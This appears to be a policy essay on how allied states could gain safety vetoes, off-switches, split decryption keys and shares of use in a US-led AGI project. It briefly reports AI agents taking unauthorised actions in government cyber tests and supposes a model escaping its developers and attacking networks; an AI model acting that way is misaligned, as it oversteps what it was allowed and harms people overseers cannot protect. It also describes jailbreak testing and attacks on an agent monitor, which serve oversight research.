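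### Off-switches

MacAskill's second safeguard gives the leaders of every founding state access to off-switches in the project's data centres. He intends the switches for use if the United States tries to take full control of the machines after the project has created AGI.

A switch in an allied country can shut down the machines there, but not those in America. Britain's key to the Thor missiles likewise covered only the missiles in Britain. The switches would therefore have to work on American data centres too, in buildings the United States controls. If a switch worked by sending a "stop" signal from London, American engineers could cut the connection before the takeover.

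Bostrom describes a design that solves this problem. Each country holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The machines keep running only while enough messages arrive, so cutting the connection would shut them down. If eight allies hold keys and the machines need three messages, any six allies can stop the machines by staying silent, but no fewer can.

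The United States could still tamper with whatever checks the messages. Engineers could quickly bypass an ordinary computer that did the checking at the entrance to the data centre. Building the check into the chips would make tampering much harder. Belfield describes a similar idea, in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. He calls this "akin to distributing a veto", and warns that designers need time to develop such features without making the chips too slow or expensive.

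A reliable switch would create new dangers. If any one founder could stop the whole project, a new prime minister could do so over a trade dispute, as could a hacker who had stolen New Zealand's key. A government could also threaten to stop the project unless the others paid it. With Bostrom's design, a rival that cut undersea cables might halt the machines by accident or on purpose. Requiring six allies to act together reduces these risks, but an ally in real danger then has to persuade five others in time.

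MacAskill offers a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of all the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. Because a founder could destroy only its own chips, misuse would do less harm, but the threat would also be weaker. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, all eight allies together could destroy 22% of them. On Belfield's trend, that would set the host back by less than three months, and the allies would lose machines they had paid for.

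### A key in nine pieces

As a third safeguard, the project would encrypt the weights, and at least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, as one way to do this.

The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone draws a sloping line that starts at height 7 on the left edge of a graph, and gives each of several people the position of a different point further along it. A person with one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can start at any height. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and follow it back to the edge to find the 7.

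The project could split the decryption key among the nine founders so that any six could recover it together. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a certain kind of curve. The project could set the key as the starting height of such a curve and give each founder one point. In the arithmetic that real systems use, five founders could learn nothing about the key from their points.

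On paper this matches the founders' test quite well. The United States would need five allies to decrypt the weights, so any four could block it by refusing. But six allies could also decrypt the weights without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file, and they might well have one, since half the data centres would be on their territory. The United States would hardly accept that. The designers could fix this by encrypting the weights twice, with one key that only the United States holds and another that any five of the eight allies can recover.

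Splitting the key nine ways protects the weights in storage, but not while the model is running. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and during training it changes them constantly. Once six founders have agreed to run a model in an American data centre, the decrypted weights are on American soil, and engineers who control the machines could try to copy them. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work on it, which would make copying harder, but the allies would have to trust hardware that an American company had probably designed.

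The allies' refusal would therefore be most useful before a model first runs, or after the project has shut it down and deleted every working copy. A commercial model that serves millions of users would rarely be in either state.

The United States could also train a new model. The project's contractor would probably be American, and its engineers would know the methods and have much of the data. If training the original took three months on all the project's machines, training a replacement on the American half would take about six, assuming training time depends only on the number of machines. The split key would then give the allies about six months to negotiate or prepare.

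### Would the United States accept these terms?

MacAskill argues that the plan would require little of the United States. The country would keep its majority of votes on ordinary business, lead a monopoly on AGI, and share the cost. It would also gain foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. Intelsat is a precedent: Forethought's study of it concluded that the United States gained more from that project than it would have by acting alone.

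Chips are the allies' best inducement. The eight allies' 15% share of the cost would save the United States only $150 billion on a trillion-dollar project, and Bostrom notes that AI companies have so far raised the capital they need from private investors. Private money cannot replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are used to make the most advanced chips. The allies could offer guaranteed supplies if the United States agreed, and threaten to withhold them or sell to China if it refused. They could also threaten to build a rival project, as European countries built Airbus as an alternative to Boeing.

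Belfield thinks a rival project could be credible. It could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if it never caught up with the United States, it would take resources that an American project needed. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they or the Europeans could replace that protection. This makes it hard for the allies that matter most to the chip supply to carry out a threat to start a rival project.

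Joining would also use up some of this leverage. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, other countries might restrain a leading AGI project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking components until they received the weights. Such pressure is less likely if the leading project is a consortium that already contains the whole supply chain. The United States therefore has a good reason to invite the allies in, and they have a good reason to settle their terms before promising any supplies.

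The case that the United States would refuse starts with its ability to act alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to bring AGI development into a single government project. The Act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts, and lets it control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. The government might use it to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a way to have government orders filled first, and thinks the government would need willing companies. On either reading, the government would need the companies' cooperation more than the allies' consent.

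Security is another obstacle. A reader of Forethought's study objected that a project with many member states could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. The US government has recently acted on much smaller worries, with the order of June 2026 and by asking companies to withhold new models from Britain's testing institute. It therefore seems unlikely to give four allies the power to stop it from deploying a model.

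MacAskill partly concedes this, writing in the newsletter version that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the off-switches. He also says he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make AI safe.

If American leaders expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they would care mostly about sharing the project's cost. If they thought AI might soon improve itself at enormous speed, they would concede more to secure the chip supply, and MacAskill thinks the allies' threats would become more believable because the allies would fear losing everything. He considers the first situation more likely but thinks the second is more likely to lead to a joint project. However, leaders who expected such rapid improvement would also see more value in controlling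 AI alone, so they could refuse a joint project.

The United States would probably accept the founders' test more readily than the off-switches, because the test covers a short list of decisions and lets it proceed with any five of eight close allies. It may accept data centres abroad more readily still if the project needs more electricity than American sites can supply quickly. It has the least reason to accept an off-switch that works on its own territory.

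MacAskill advises the allies to form a coalition first and negotiate with Washington as a group, as European governments did over Intelsat. Under his voting rule, four allies that kept their promises to one another would also have a veto from the first day.

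## Which of the two would allies need from an AGI project?

An ally is unlikely to get everything it asks for, so it should first decide which harm it fears most. If it fears missing the economic benefits of AGI, a share of use helps, provided the host honours it. If it fears an accident, only a say in safety decisions helps, because an accident would harm the ally whatever its share of use. If it fears that the host will use AGI to dominate it, neither right offers much protection unless the ally can enforce it.

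### Exclusion, accident and domination

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the first harm as a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that builds its economy on American or Chinese AI gives the supplier power to copy its data, set harsh terms or cut off its access. But if it avoids foreign AI for this reason, its companies and armed forces may fall behind. A share of use addresses the weakness but can deepen the dependency, because a country with plenty of assured computing time has less reason to pay for alternatives.

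An accident is different because nobody can opt out of it. Suppose a model in a Texas data centre escapes its developers' control and starts attacking computer networks. Hospitals in Osaka would be in as much danger as those in Houston, and Japan's 10% of the computing hours would not make them safer. But a decision weeks earlier to run another test or stop the training could have helped.

The timing of allies' decision rights therefore matters. As *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out, a model can become dangerous during training, or while only its developer's staff are using it. A veto over public release would come too late in those cases. An ally with a large share of use might also be slower to use a safety veto, since a pause would delay its own companies' access to the next model.

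A host whose AI gave it a decisive lead in cyber operations or weapons could dominate its allies by issuing an ultimatum over trade, military bases or territory. A host willing to do that would also be willing to ignore a vote. An ally would need safeguards that worked without the host's cooperation, such as off-switches, split keys or machines on its own soil, and would need them before the host's lead was so large that they no longer mattered to it. A share of use would help a little if the ally could run the model at home and use it for its own defence.

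### A small model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. It leaves out domination and compares the other two harms.

A share of use is worth *r* × *s* × *B* × (1 − *p*) to an ally, where *r* is the chance that the host honours the share, *s* is the ally's share of the project's total benefit *B*, and *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the benefit. A veto over safety decisions is worth *d* × *L* − *c*, where *d* is the amount by which the veto lowers the chance of catastrophe, *L* is the ally's loss in a catastrophe, and *c* is the loss from delay.

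Suppose the project is worth 100 and the ally's share is 5%. The host has an 80% chance of honouring the share, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The share is then worth 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.9 = 3.6. Suppose also that the veto cuts the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, that the ally would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and that it loses 0.5 from delay. The veto is then worth 0.02 × 200 − 0.5 = 3.5.

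The two rights are almost equal, so modest changes reverse their order:

| Assumption | Share of use | Safety veto | Worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.6 | 3.5 | Share, barely |
| Host less reliable (*r* = 0.5) | 2.25 | 3.5 | Veto |
| Host more reliable (*r* = 0.95) | 4.3 | 3.5 | Share |
| Veto removes less risk (*d* = 0.01) | 3.6 | 1.5 | Share |
| Veto removes more risk (*d* = 0.03) | 3.6 | 5.5 | Veto |

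With the other numbers unchanged, the veto is worth more than the share if the host has less than about a 78% chance of honouring the share, or if the veto removes more than about 2.05 percentage points of risk. The starting values probably overstate the value of both rights. Iran and Turkey would have rated their hosts less than 80% reliable. A veto that removed two of the ten percentage points of risk would prevent a fifth of all catastrophes, which it could do only if the host obeyed it and the ally recognised the danger in time.

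People disagree most about the size of the loss. If a catastrophe is assigned a loss of 200, the ally would lose 40 times what its full share could bring. Someone who thinks the catastrophe might be human extinction would choose a far larger number. At 2,000, the starting veto is worth 39.5, and it would be worth more than the share even if it reduced the risk by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The share would appeal more to someone who expects AI accidents to resemble ordinary industrial ones and so chooses a much smaller number.

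A veto can also make a share more valuable. Suppose the host needs the allies' agreement to cut off an ally's access, and this raises the chance that the host honours the share from 80% to 95%. The share is then worth 4.3 instead of 3.6, even if the veto does nothing for safety. But a host that breaks its promises about computing time may also ignore the veto. The ally would be much more likely to get its share if its hours ran on machines that the host could not switch off.

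The model also implies that allies that negotiate one by one will tend to ask for too much use and too little say over safety. Japan's share of use benefits only Japan, while a Japanese safety veto protects everyone. If eight allies each stood to lose 200, the same two-point cut in risk would be worth 32 to them together, but each would count only its own 4 when deciding what to bargain for.

### What Britain's testers have found

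Britain already has some influence over American models without a vote. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, tests models before and after release. Britain's AI minister said in a written answer to Parliament that the Institute had tested more than 30 models (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The Institute assesses what a model can do, tries to get past its safeguards and tells the company what it could improve.

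The Institute has found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarised the Institute's first two years of testing. But the safeguards were improving. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

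Its more recent tests concern what AI agents do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. In late July 2026 the Institute ran 122 cyber tests with agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests but found no resulting real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

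Companies have changed their safeguards because of such tests. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described weaknesses they had fixed after British and American government testers reported them. But no company is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of what the Institute found.

The most telling example is Fable 5, which Anthropic released a week before a House of Lords exchange about it on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A peer said the Institute had found ways round the model's safeguards before the launch, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The minister confirmed that the Institute had tested the model but did not say what it had found. She said the government had advised companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

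If the peer's account is accurate, it shows that the US government had a power over the model's release that Britain lacked. The British findings did not change the launch date, whereas the American directive that month, according to another peer, gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the model from foreigners. The account does not show that Anthropic should have waited. The Institute finds a way past every model's safeguards, so a bypass alone cannot be a reason to block a release.

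### What the Institute can compel

The Institute cannot compel anything and sees models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The US government showed in September 2026 that it can override those agreements, when it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the Institute. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official explaining the request: "Because they're American companies".

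The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which fits poorly with how Anthropic handled Mythos 5. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had limited that model to selected American organisations but still let the Institute test it. Anthropic let nobody outside the United States see Mythos 5.1. At about the same time, though, the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost access altogether.

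Britain regained its wider access in October after Narayan lobbied for it, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit). The Institute was soon testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

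Some members of Parliament want legal powers instead. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory right to see models and of any power to stop them. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government has also proposed a clause in a cyber-security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

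These powers would be strongest over what companies do in Britain. A regulator could keep a model from British customers and might fine a company that refused an inspection. Companies would weigh these penalties against the value of the British market, and Google DeepMind also has many of its researchers in London. But the regulator could not stop a training run in Texas, and an American company given conflicting orders by the British and American governments would obey its own government.

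### What outside evaluators add

American laboratories have also promised to let private evaluators look inside them. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further by promising to embed evaluators in their offices.

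Anthropic has since given six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publish its assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers see less and need permission to publish.

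METR has been willing to criticise its hosts. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, a METR staff member and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses.

The companies still choose their evaluators and set most of the terms. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and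 Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and runs a joint business group with Accenture. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October.

Embedded evaluators can embarrass a company but cannot stop it. They also don't work for allied governments, which learn METR's conclusions when the public does and have no say in what it tests. The arrangement is useful to allies mainly as a template. If an AGI project gave allied testers the terms METR has at Anthropic, those testers would see more than the Institute does now, and see it earlier. Washington would also find it harder to keep their findings quiet.

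### Buy access, build a rival or stop the race

Instead of joining an American project, allies could buy access to American models, build their own, or try to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Each option makes sense as a response to a different harm.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) prefers access for now. He thinks allies should make themselves useful to the American AI industry, adopt AI well and secure deals that draw American companies into their economies. For example, an ally might build data centres for an American company on condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the ally's country. The company would have its own reasons to lobby Washington against cutting off the ally's access. But Leicht doubts that economic incentives can bind the current administration, so no ally could fully rely on such a deal.

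If access fails, he estimates that a serious allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for some 3 million advanced chips and the buildings for them, and about $65 billion for staff. Another $80 billion would fund measures such as cheaper electricity and payments to people who lose out, to keep voters from turning against the project. To stop the United States from blocking chip exports, members would threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chipmakers need.

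Leicht would give full votes only to full members, because he wants decisions to stay quick. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access in a lower tier. An ally-led project could therefore leave its smaller contributors with much the same deal that the United States might offer its allies, in which they can use the AI but don't have much say in decisions.

He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they depend on Washington for security and might prefer deals of their own. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He argues that members would have to commit most of their money and equipment irrevocably, because the United States would try to buy them off one at a time, but he predicts that none of this will happen.

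Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose pooling the computing power, researchers and data of "AI bridge powers", their term for countries with real AI capabilities but too little scale to compete alone. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Members could contribute money, hardware, data or staff and receive access in proportion. Governments would oversee the project but let its leaders run it, so that decisions would not have to wait for governments to agree.

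The two plans disagree mainly about whether better methods can make up for lower spending. Abecassis and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading computing cluster of 2028 would cost about $21 billion. They argued that members could choose promising methods and focus on reliability, and so reach the frontier without matching American spending. They also think a project that fell short would still leave its members with talent, data and infrastructure. Leicht considers new methods unlikely to succeed and says a project that only follows the frontier would not solve the problem. Brookings expected five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. Much of that serves customers, which a new project would not have to do at first, but the figure still supports Leicht's view of the cost.

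If an allied project worked, it would protect allies well against exclusion and moderately well against domination. It would do little to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, and might make one more likely by adding another competitor to the race.

Advocates of prevention start from that problem. They argue that a middle power in an American project is betting that the United States will keep superintelligence under control and that it will respect its allies' sovereignty once it no longer needs them. A seat on a council would not make either much more likely. They conclude that middle powers should act together to stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

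One draft agreement would do this through trade. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. Penalties could escalate to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30% of the output but only about 9% of the people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

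The argument is convincing about the weakness of a seat, but much less so about whether the coalition could hold. Japan and South Korea would have to embargo the country that defends them, and even by the draft's own account, economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes it is close to success. The measures left at that point would risk a war.

In the earlier model's rough terms, holding both the share and the veto would be worth about 7.2 to an ally, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, because the veto also protects the share. If the coalition succeeded and cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, that would be worth 10 to the ally. Since the ally would forgo that 7.2, prevention would be the better choice only if the trade war cost it less than 2.8. If the loss in a catastrophe were 2,000, prevention would be worth far more than almost any trade war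 could cost, so people who expect extinction and people who expect ordinary accidents will probably never agree about prevention.

### Would vetoes cause deadlock?

A veto used carelessly could stall the project, and a rival with lower safety standards might then get ahead, which would undo some of the veto's reduction in risk. An ally could also block a safe model to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over steel tariffs.

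Much depends on whether the project continues or waits when members disagree about a model's safety. It would continue if the allies had to prove the model dangerous to stop it, but wait if the project had to show that the model was safe before moving to the next stage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends the second rule for an American government project. It would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what a model is allowed to do. The proposal includes no foreign members, but allied experts could sit on such a board.

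The rule could also limit how long an objection lasts. Any one ally might be able to pause a training run for 30 days after an AI model failed an agreed test, with the pause ending then unless several other allies supported it. In the model, the veto has no net benefit once an ally's losses from delay reach 4. If each 30-day pause meant a loss of 0.5, eight pauses would cancel the veto's benefit, and any more would leave the ally worse off than if it had no veto. An ally that kept stopping the project over minor problems would soon reach that point.

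A limit like this also weakens the veto when it matters most. If the problem is real and takes a year to fix, a 30-day hold only gives allies time to persuade others. That may still be worth having, since the host would have to explain itself before going ahead.

### Do small states know enough to use a veto?

Britain shows that a country can afford to become good at testing AI long before it can afford to build it. NDTV Profit describes its Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a claim that the Institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. In October 2026, the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is far less than a frontier computing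 cluster costs.

Most allies have nothing comparable, but they could share a team. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A joint team would also make each ally less tempted to leave the checking to others, a temptation Aghion and Tirole identified.

The objection is right, however, that nobody knows enough to judge reliably whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are a good guide to how a model will behave outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. This uncertainty is a reason to require the host to show that a model is safe, since an ally will often be unable to prove that it isn't. It is not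 a reason to leave the decision to the host's experts, who have the same difficulty.

Expertise also goes out of date. Testers who miss two or three generations of models will know much less about the next one, so an ally that loses access for long enough may be unable to use a veto it still holds.

### Would the United States refuse?

The US administration would probably refuse to give allies a broad veto. It insisted on testing American models before its closest ally could see them, so it is unlikely to let that ally stop one. But the September request was about who tested first, and a month later American officials accepted British testing again.

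Allies could therefore ask for less than a veto and still gain something. They might seek a fixed testing period before each major training stage, a right to publish their findings, and a rule that the host must answer those findings in writing before continuing. These terms would give American officials and legislators who were already worried a reason to act. Anthropic has accepted fairly similar terms from METR.

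The United States has more reason to agree if an ally's testers know something it needs, and less if it thinks the ally would use the access to help its own companies. Allied testers would therefore probably have to accept strict secrecy about how the models work.

A host that refuses even a short hold after a failed safety test is probably also less likely to honour a share of use when doing so becomes inconvenient. An ally that meets such a refusal should value its share less and spend more on alternatives.

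### How needs differ between allies

Britain has the strongest case for putting safety decisions first, because the host already uses its testers and it lacks a chip industry like South Korea's to bargain with. Its main weakness is that its access depends on goodwill, so it should want a treaty that guarantees testing both during training and before release. It also needs some use of the most capable models for defence. Two British government trials with frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit, and attackers with a better model would find more. The government also wants to depend less on foreign technology. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced money for chip design and cyber defence, and Narayan said that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

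Japan would gain more from a share of use than from decision rights. Its strengths are in manufacturing and robotics, and its factories hold operating data that foreign developers cannot easily collect. Brookings notes that companies can train a shared model without letting the raw data leave the plant. Japan should therefore value a licensed copy of the project's model that it can adapt and run at home more than hours on a machine in the United States. It would also need spare chips, which Brookings suggests middle powers buy and store jointly. Japan's dependence on American protection makes it unlikely to threaten anyone over a safety decision, so it would benefit from a veto that several allies exercise together.

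South Korea has a similar industrial base but more to lose from a project that restricts training elsewhere. It is paying several groups of companies to develop Korean models. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings. Under a plan like MacAskill's, which lets the United States refuse permission for outside training runs, a vote on those permissions might be worth more to South Korea than extra computing time. South Korea is well placed to ask for a vote, because its companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the project would need new deliveries for every generation of chips.

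Canada has researchers, electricity and room for data centres. It also has the most reason to worry about domination. Most of its exports go to the United States, and Leicht cites Canada as proof of how quickly an alliance can deteriorate. A promise of computing time or a vote it could not enforce would be a poor reward for a country in that position. Canada should offer to host part of the project on condition that it owns the site and the machines, that Canadians operate them, and that the site can train models as well as run them. If an American company owned the data centre and could run it from across the border, Canada would supply land and electricity and get very little control in return.
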